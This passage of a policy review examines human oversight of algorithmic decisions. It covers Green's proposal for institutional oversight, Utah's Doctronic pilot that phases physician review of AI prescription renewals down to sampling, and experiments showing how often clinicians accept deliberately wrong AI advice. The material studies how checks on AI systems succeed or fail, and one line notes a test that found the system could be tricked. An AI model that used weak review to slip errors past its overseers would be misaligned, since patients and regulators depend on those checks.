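Explanations also do not necessarily help reviewers notice errors. The European Union's briefing cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation. A clear explanation can lead an expert to a wrong conclusion, particularly if it leaves out whatever makes the patient unusual.

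The third assumption is that the reviewer wants what the affected person needs. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went out. Many processed them without proper review while working to targets that rewarded volume. This is a problem for laws like California's, because the physician who must review an insurer's refusals may work for the insurer.

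### Naming the reviewer's job

All these rules are vague about what the human reviewer is supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. The reviewer may be there to correct errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of the person affected, or answer for the outcome. The reviewer may also be there to stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or link the system to its users.

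These jobs need different conditions. Correcting errors takes time, skill and evidence that doesn't come from the software. Slowing the process takes only a delay, which a tired reviewer can provide as well as an alert one. Giving reasons requires understanding the decision, but not the power to change it. If a rule requires only that a person be involved, an agency can comply by giving the reviewer the easiest job while the public assumes she is doing the hardest. The jobs can also conflict. An agency that measures its reviewers by the number of cases they clear makes it harder for them to slow anything down.

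Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after 1950s lists of tasks that "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm does badly at something people do well, so they add a person to the process. They expect the person's flexibility to make up for the algorithm's rigidity, but the person may instead add slowness and bias.

In 1979, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant uncovered the reactor core after their instruments wrongly showed a valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, and the plant had done too little to plan and train for that kind of emergency, so the accident was not the simple human error it appeared to be. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who are lawyers, disagree strongly about how much good algorithms do. Price thinks that doctors often won't improve on medical AI, while Crootof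 and Kaminski are more sceptical of the machines. They take no side on whether a given decision should involve a person, but argue that a law requiring one should regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together.

### Proof before adoption

Green wants to replace the general requirement for a reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a report justifying the choice and get approval from the public or an elected body. He would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well independent, transparent tests support the algorithm. Green combines these two considerations as follows.

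| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Algorithm decides mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Sentencing belongs in the right-hand column of Green's grid, since a judge has to balance the risk of reoffending against other aims. Green wrote about government, but if his grid applied to medicine, looking for tumours on a mammogram would fall towards the left, and well-tested software might need little case-by-case review. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse. He therefore objects to untested review, and would let some systems run with hardly any review.

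Where people and an algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep records of how staff respond to the algorithm, including whether their overrides differ by race. As a model for public approval, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want, and the council decides after a public meeting. A council vote gives the decision democratic authority but does not test the tool's accuracy, and a majority might approve a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority.

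Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports the demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but it has no agreed measure of whether reviewers protect people's rights well enough, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is. A confident report could hide that disagreement. Laux is also more cautious than Green about the evidence on reviewers, since he considers the findings on automation bias unsettled and suggests that experts may sometimes trust their own judgement too much instead. He concludes that researchers need to test each system where people use it.

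Laux's own proposal borrows from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by planning for untrustworthy officials, with elections, courts and limited terms. Laux would plan for fallible reviewers through six similar principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability before the courts, and transparency. A jury has twelve members partly because one might be corrupt, and a second reviewer offers similar protection. Rotating the auditors who check AI systems would make it harder for developers to win them over, but each new auditor would know less about the system. Following the principles wouldn't show how many errors a hospital's reviewers miss, but it would make it harder for the hospital to avoid the question, and it would still do some good if the reviewers turned out to be poor.

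### Two replies to Green

Defenders of expert review can say that Green has only shown that review fails when rushed, untrained staff are given unexplained scores, and that a radiologist with good images and enough time might do much better. Green accepts that review can improve, and says how much is an open empirical question. He mentions promising methods, such as asking people to record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that these will be enough, partly because an agency is asking its staff to check a machine that it bought to outperform them, a problem Bainbridge described in factories.

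That doubt is strongest where the reviewer has the same information as the algorithm and uses it less well. It is weaker where she has information the algorithm lacks, such as that a scar came from last year's surgery. Green's evidence covers many settings but comes largely from courts, policing and experiments with lay people, so it can't show that every kind of expert fails. His proposal doesn't require that, because an agency that believes its reviewers are good can test them and publish the results. There is still dispute over what agencies should do before the results are in. Green would have them assume that review doesn't work until someone shows that it does.

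The other reply is that removing the reviewer leaves the same system with one check fewer. Green agrees that simply removing the reviewer would be wrong, but he argues that the agency should first have asked whether the system was fit to use at all. Suppose that caseworkers deciding by hand wrongly refuse 2 in 100 valid claims. An agency buys software that wrongly refuses 4 in 100, expecting caseworkers to catch three of those four. They catch only one, so 3 in 100 people with valid claims lose money they are owed. Removing the caseworkers would raise that to 4, so the defenders are right to keep them. But the agency would have done better not to buy the software, which it bought because it trusted a check that nobody had tested.

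The reply also depends on the reviewer correcting more mistakes than she introduces. If Green is right about American judges, that isn't true in some courts, and the tool might predict better there without the override. It would still leave out everything a judge should consider besides risk, which is why Green would keep people in charge of sentencing however accurate the tool was.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. While an agency runs its experiments, people keep making the decisions themselves, with whatever errors and prejudices they have, and a good algorithm may arrive late or never. The proposal also centres on the decision to adopt, so it gives less help to a hospital that has used its software for three years without measuring its radiologists' corrections. That hospital can still run the tests. Until it has the results, it should keep having radiologists check individual scans, even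 though the value of that check is unknown, unless it has reason to think that they spoil more readings than they correct.

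## The case for ending case-by-case review of proven systems

A hospital or agency that measures its software and its reviewers, as Green recommends, may find that the software rarely makes a serious mistake. Advocates of ending case-by-case review see it as a temporary stage, like a trainee doctor's period of supervised work. Once the system's decisions have matched those of qualified people often enough, they would have reviewers check only a sample. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, includes a state-monitored "digital residency" for AI among its long-term models.

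The main argument is that review makes patients wait. Doctronic, an American company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, argued this when it asked Utah to let its software renew prescriptions. Its proposal is part of the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the company and the state signed in October 2025 despite its title. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and clinicians often renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Patients waiting for a renewal may run out of the drug.

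Researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. His definition includes patients who can't afford the drug, so faster renewals would address only part of that 30%.

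Utah's officials also argue that Doctronic should be compared with ordinary care, which is often hasty. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians covering for colleagues who work through queues of refill requests with only a limited look at each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office used these examples to argue against making Doctronic obtain every patient's full medical record, but they also bear on whether a doctor should have to approve every renewal.

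The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the office admits. A pharmacist sees the patient and may remember her, and an emergency refill is only temporary. The office also has little national data on how closely clinicians examine each renewal, so nobody knows whether the software does better or worse than they do.

Doctronic's founders have a commercial interest in ending case-by-case review, since the company can sell more prescription renewals if its doctors don't have to read them. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can now, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

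### What Doctronic may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a regulator to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. Its agreement with Doctronic became public on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

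The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners and drugs for asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

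A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy.

Otherwise, the AI system passes the case to a physician. The agreement requires this when the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

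### From full review to a sample

The signed agreement divides physician review into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, study the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

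Press accounts differ on these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico report from January 2026, says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement set a total of 250 patients, but the state later changed the rule. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before it can advance, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase and allows sampling only from the third.

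Requiring a count for each group instead of a total made the test much stricter. Under the original rule, the software could have finished the first phase with 250 patients, most of them on blood pressure tablets, and then begun renewing blood thinners without prior review. Even the full 1,250 patients would have averaged fewer than seven per drug on the list.

A run of cases without a serious error is also weaker evidence than it might seem. If physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.24%, or about one renewal in 400. Both figures assume the physicians would have noticed every serious error.

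Suppose that Doctronic reached 10,000 renewals a month, that a physician took three minutes to review each, and that one in 1,000 was dangerous. Reviewing every renewal would take 500 hours a month, and reviewing a 5% sample would take 25, saving roughly the working time of three doctors. But ten patients a month would receive a dangerous renewal with no physician to stop it, and the month's sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. The number a reviewer would have stopped depends on her detection rate, and she would also delay some patients whose renewals were fine. Advocates of withdrawal can reasonably say that three doctors would do more good elsewhere, but to show it they need a figure for the errors that reviewers catch.

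Doctronic's agreement also uses how often physicians agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum percentage. Utah's later, stricter agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before sampling begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

A system can also change after it has passed, whereas a hospital that releases a trainee from supervision can expect the same doctor the next week. Doctronic promises regular updates and continuous improvement in its proposal, but the agreement does not require the software to return to the first phase after an update.

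### The malpractice cover

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician. The signed agreement contains no insurance clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now tells the public that every company in the programme must either carry malpractice cover for harm involving AI or insure itself, which protects a patient only if the company can pay.

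However, when state officials examined Doctronic's terms of service in May 2026, they found that the company disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

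Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner. But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals that relied on the software, if she had no direct contact with the patient. This keeps her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also makes her less accountable than a patient might expect. Patients keep their right to sue.

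### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

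Out of every 100 requests, reviewers would have accepted about 65 renewals and questioned about 7. They would have endorsed about 19 escalations and found 9 unnecessary. The software and the physicians agreed on about 85 requests, and when they differed, the software was more often the cautious one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed that caution and did not plan to reduce it soon. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

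Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, which affects how precise the agreement rate is. If there were 250 cases, the software recommended 180 renewals, and the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, given sampling error alone.

A higher figure of 97% has also circulated. It is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. But the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the score. Two doctors who each approved 91% of renewals at random would score even higher, because at least one of them would approve about 99%. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard the state set for Legion.

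After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported on safety in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it had heard of no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A third-party test had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

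### What 91% agreement can't show

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 30 are unsafe. One physician reads every case closely and questions 90, including 27 of the unsafe ones. Another approves by habit and stops only when a laboratory result is missing from the form. He also questions 90, but only 3 of them are unsafe. Both agree with the software 91% of the time, but the first catches 90% of the unsafe renewals and the second catches 10%. If the state relied on the second physician's agreement rate, it would end prior review without learning how many unsafe renewals the software recommends.

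Even a careful physician can miss errors, because she depends on the software for information. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on what the software had gathered. According to the state's memorandum, a pharmacy record doesn't reliably show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a trend in blood pressure. If the patient doesn't mention one of these and the software doesn't draw it out, the physician will probably approve the renewal too, and the shared mistake will count as agreement.

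The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. This matters even if they were honest, because they were checking decisions that their employer's product had already made, and Doctronic could end prior review sooner if they agreed with the product.

In a blind review, a physician would decide from the patient's answers and records without seeing the software's recommendation, so it could not influence her. Someone would then compare the two decisions. If two physicians separately reviewed the same cases, the state would also learn how often doctors disagree with each other. The state claims in its slides that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree among themselves. That would be a good result, but the slides include no figures or explanation of how the agreement was measured.

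Independent review addresses the reviewers' incentives, because physicians paid by the state or a university have no stake in the company's progress. They would still need to interview some patients again or read their full records to find out what the software had failed to ask. Planting some requests known to be unsafe would measure the detection rate directly.

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence can't fill the gap. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. But Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study, and deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-term drug no longer suits a patient.

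### The medical board and Michelle Mello

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although Doctronic's proposal had promised to share results with it. Its main medical objection was that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions, not merely an administrative step. The board argued that a patient who keeps refilling without assessment may spend years on a drug that no longer suits her.

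Green would let well-tested software run with little review where a decision needs little discretion. Doctronic thinks prescription renewals qualify, but the board disagrees. Each may be right about some drugs, since renewing an allergy tablet takes less judgement than renewing a blood thinner.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It also objected that the board, 11 of whose 14 members had signed, should have acted in a public meeting, and it invited the board to examine the pilot's data, including its agreement rates.

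The point about physician review addresses only part of the board's complaint. Review protected patients in April as well as the reviewers could, but the board also worried about software renewing prescriptions without prior review. The state defended the pilot by citing physician review, a safeguard the pilot is designed to remove.

About two weeks later, the state also acknowledged in its memorandum that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is the setting Doctronic works in. It still recommended that the company only encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video visit, because a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office reasoned that the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring recent laboratory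 results for four drugs still on the list: three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since done so.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised different concerns in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her article. She recognised the pilot's safeguards and its possible value to patients who struggle to get renewals. But she found little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation, and noted that the company disclaimed liability. She also warned that automatic renewal would make check-ups less common, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of those visits.

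TechTarget reports that Mello also worries about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The state has acted on several of her points. It published the May results, as it had promised in January, pressed Doctronic on its terms and began a third-party evaluation. Mello is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

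The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone could not show that the software was safe to work independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and wrongful refusals before the state allowed any renewal without prior review. That is a reasonable standard for withdrawing prior review, but the state can collect some of this evidence only by running the pilot.

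### More companies and outside evaluators

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its pilot was still in the first phase about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), in ASCO AI in Oncology, reports that Utah added three pilots to its programme in October. August AI will handle refills, Expect Fitness will provide care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. All three could eventually deliver care without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the programme, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

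Nolla's software will write first prescriptions, which Doctronic's may not do. That is a wider scope than the state allowed in January, although each company has its own agreement and the state has set stricter conditions for Nolla's software.

| | Doctronic, as signed in 2025 | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review before the drug is issued** | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
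| **Agreement needed to move on** | No figure | More than 98% | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stop |
| **Review of every case afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| **Continuing sample** | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's patients must be adults, and the software must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. A serious harm or critical failure returns the system to full physician review, which partly addresses the concern that systems may change after they have passed. Requiring two physicians will show how often they disagree, but both could still be deferring to the same recommendation.

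Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators are now part of the programme. The state plans for auditing firms and academic health organisations to examine de-identified decision records and test the safeguards. Checking records can confirm a company's arithmetic and expose bad decisions, but it can't reveal a symptom the software never asked about.

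Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026, and the state had told the public that any extension would be a new decision. A year of full physician review would be a reason to extend the pilot, but prior review should not end for any group of drugs until physicians from outside the company have judged a good number of cases in that group without seeing the software's answer.

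## Whether expert reviewers catch AI errors

Utah's agreement rates did not include the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, which is the figure that matters most for expert review. Several research teams have measured this by showing clinicians advice that supposedly comes from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, an assumption that "does not always hold true". The experiments give some idea of how often this assumption fails, and for whom.

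### Wrong gradings on mammograms

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

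When the AI's suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%, down from 82.3% with correct suggestions. Even the most experienced group therefore failed to correct more than half of the wrong gradings.

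The radiologists never graded the mammograms without help, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. The drop from 82% to 46% combines the harm from a wrong AI suggestion with the loss of help from a correct one. A wrong category also doesn't always mean wrong care, since BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening.

A newer study, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, includes the missing baseline of how readers perform without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 mammograms on their own, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when using the tool, which had left the tumours unmarked.

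This is the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert, except that these were trained readers looking for one thing. Nothing was hidden from them, but the lack of an alert apparently made them less willing to report a cancer that most of them had reported six weeks before.

Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes. In cases where the tool had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, against 0.47 when they read unaided. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. It fits misplaced deference somewhat better than negligence, the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. But the fixation rate can't settle which one occurred, because it doesn't show whether the readers looked at the tumour itself.

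The tool's false alarms did much less harm. The tool had marked another 14 mammograms that were normal, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. Both rates are low, so these mammograms look suspicious to people too. Readers may have improved because the tool gives each mark a score out of 100. On one normal mammogram, it scored two marks at 35 and a third at 10. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall that woman when reading alone, but only two did after seeing the scores.

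Chen's team concluded that vendors should put more effort into avoiding missed cancers than into avoiding false alarms, which people may dismiss for themselves. The study was a pilot with ten readers. All of them read unaided first, so a change in their habits over the six weeks could account for part of the difference, but a fall of 32 points is hard to explain that way.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot

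Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied diagnosis, a broader task than grading an image, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference sources.

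The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

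Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The diagnosis physicians considered most likely was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the raw gap in those three was about twice as large, or 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the rest of the second group may never have seen the errors.

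Forty-four physicians is a small sample, and the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records that 50 had enrolled. The cases were also invented. A more serious objection is that both groups received AI advice, so the result may only show that false information misleads people, whatever its source. Physicians would probably also do worse after reading a wrong diagnosis in a textbook or hearing one from a confident colleague.

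To separate the two explanations, a trial would give some physicians a wrong recommendation under ChatGPT's name and others the identical recommendation under a senior colleague's name. If both groups did equally badly, the harm would come from the wrong advice itself. If the ChatGPT group did worse, something about the advice coming from a machine would be adding to the harm. The trial would also need a group of physicians who got no advice, to show how much worse each of the other groups did than it would have unaided. Sánchez similarly treats results from trials without the necessary comparison group as a "signal" that needs further testing.

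### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) have already run most of that trial with chest X-rays, in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images often but with less training. Human experts had written all the diagnoses, but half of the participants thought they came from an AI system and half from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, two of the eight diagnoses were wrong.

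Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than identical advice labelled as human, but followed it just as much. If a hospital surveyed its radiologists about a new tool, they could therefore report distrusting it and still rarely overrule it.

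Individual doctors' results varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong, and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases per person are too few to judge how easily any one doctor is misled, but neither years of experience nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would be. The gap between good and bad advice was widest in cases where the abnormality was in a spot that readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Reviewers may therefore be worst at catching an AI system's errors in the cases where they need its help.

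This supports the objection to the Qazi trial, since physicians followed bad advice from a person as readily as from a machine. But a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI system. All the advice in that study was correct, so they may well have been more accurate because they were more willing to follow the machine.

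The argument over labels matters less when a hospital wants to know how many errors its reviewers catch, because a missed cancer is still missed even if a colleague's mistake would have had the same effect. The label matters more when the hospital compares using the AI with working without it. If a radiologist defers just as readily to a trainee's draft report, the old arrangement had this weakness too, and the question becomes whether the software or the trainee is wrong more often.

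### Dermatologists who kept to their own answers

In other experiments, specialists seem to resist bad advice rather well. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of about 15 years in the field. Each judged 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider that ran from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI system's estimate beside their own and could move the slider again. They knew the system was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24.

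Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but the difference was very small. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the averages for correct and incorrect advice both round to 0.1, so the dermatologists hardly changed their judgments in either case. Their overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%.

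In 569 cases, dermatologists judged the lesion correctly before seeing wrong advice from the AI system, and they kept their answer in 487 of them (85.6%). But when they were wrong at first and the system was right, they also kept their answer about 90% of the time. This looks more like general reluctance to change than skill in telling good advice from bad.

A Swedish study of ear infections is a useful comparison because it counted answers in the same way. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 people: 33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training for general practice and 78 medical students. Participants diagnosed each photograph alone, then diagnosed them all again in a new order with suggestions from an invented AI system, which was wrong about three photographs.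 The table below uses the published counts from both studies.

| | Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | Doctors and students (Hedman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first, then saw wrong advice** | 82 of 569 ended up wrong (14%) | 174 of 322 ended up wrong (54%) |
| **Wrong at first, then saw correct advice** | 139 of 1,384 ended up right (10%) | 784 of 1,530 ended up right (51%) |

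The Swedish participants changed their minds about half the time when the system disagreed with them, and the dermatologists about one time in nine. Neither group switched more often when the advice was correct than when it was wrong. The dermatologists' record looks slightly worse than it was because Küper and colleagues counted a slider left near the middle as a wrong answer, so a small move of the slider could turn a correct judgement into an incorrect one.

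Much of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from when participants saw the advice. The dermatologists saw it immediately after committing to an answer, which was still on the screen. The Swedish participants viewed each eardrum for 30 seconds and saw it again later among twenty others, by which time many had probably forgotten their first answer. Some of their switching was noise, since they also changed 9% of their correct answers when the system agreed with them. The dermatologists were also judging lesions in their own specialty. If timing does matter this much, hospitals can have reviewers decide before they see the output.

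Even so, wrong advice made the dermatologists less accurate. On the pictures that the system misjudged, they were right 51% of the time before seeing its estimate and 44% afterwards. When they had made the same mistake as the system, its advice gave them no reason to reconsider, and by the published counts they corrected themselves in only 3 of 546 such cases.

### Nurses who scored points for rejecting bad advice

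A pilot study published in October 2026 had a result closer to the Swedish one. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short fictional cases to 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each case came with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation, which the participant accepted or rejected. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each answer, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

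The reviewers accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (about 16%). They accepted the wrong ones even though more than half of the advice was wrong and the researchers told them so, case by case. They gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, so they sensed a problem but still accepted many of them. The radiologists in Gaube's study showed a similar gap between their opinion of the advice and their use of it.

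Several things limit the study as evidence about expert review. Nurses don't usually make the final diagnosis, and Choudhury and colleagues did not set out to test whether they could. The participants came from a paid online panel that relied on self-reported qualifications. Half of the cases went to people with only 45 seconds to answer, and the analysis counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Unless all 50 were for correct recommendations, people accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations they answered.

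### What experience protects against

Sceptics and defenders of review both cite experience, because if a tool misled only novices, that would be a reason to keep review and assign it to senior reviewers. Hedman and colleagues report a score they call automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the system misled people. The score falls from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience, so they conclude that the most experienced doctors were not misled.

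The score is the number of correct answers that people abandoned after seeing wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. A score of 0.9 means people abandoned nine correct answers for every ten they kept, or about 47%. The students' score of 1.4 means they abandoned about 58%. On the three photographs that the system got wrong, the most experienced doctors fell from 56% correct to 36%, a larger drop in points than the students' fall from 35% to 17%. Experience helped the doctors start out more accurate and keep a larger share of that accuracy, but wrong advice still misled them.

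Those three photographs were also harder to diagnose than the rest. Without help, people had diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect.

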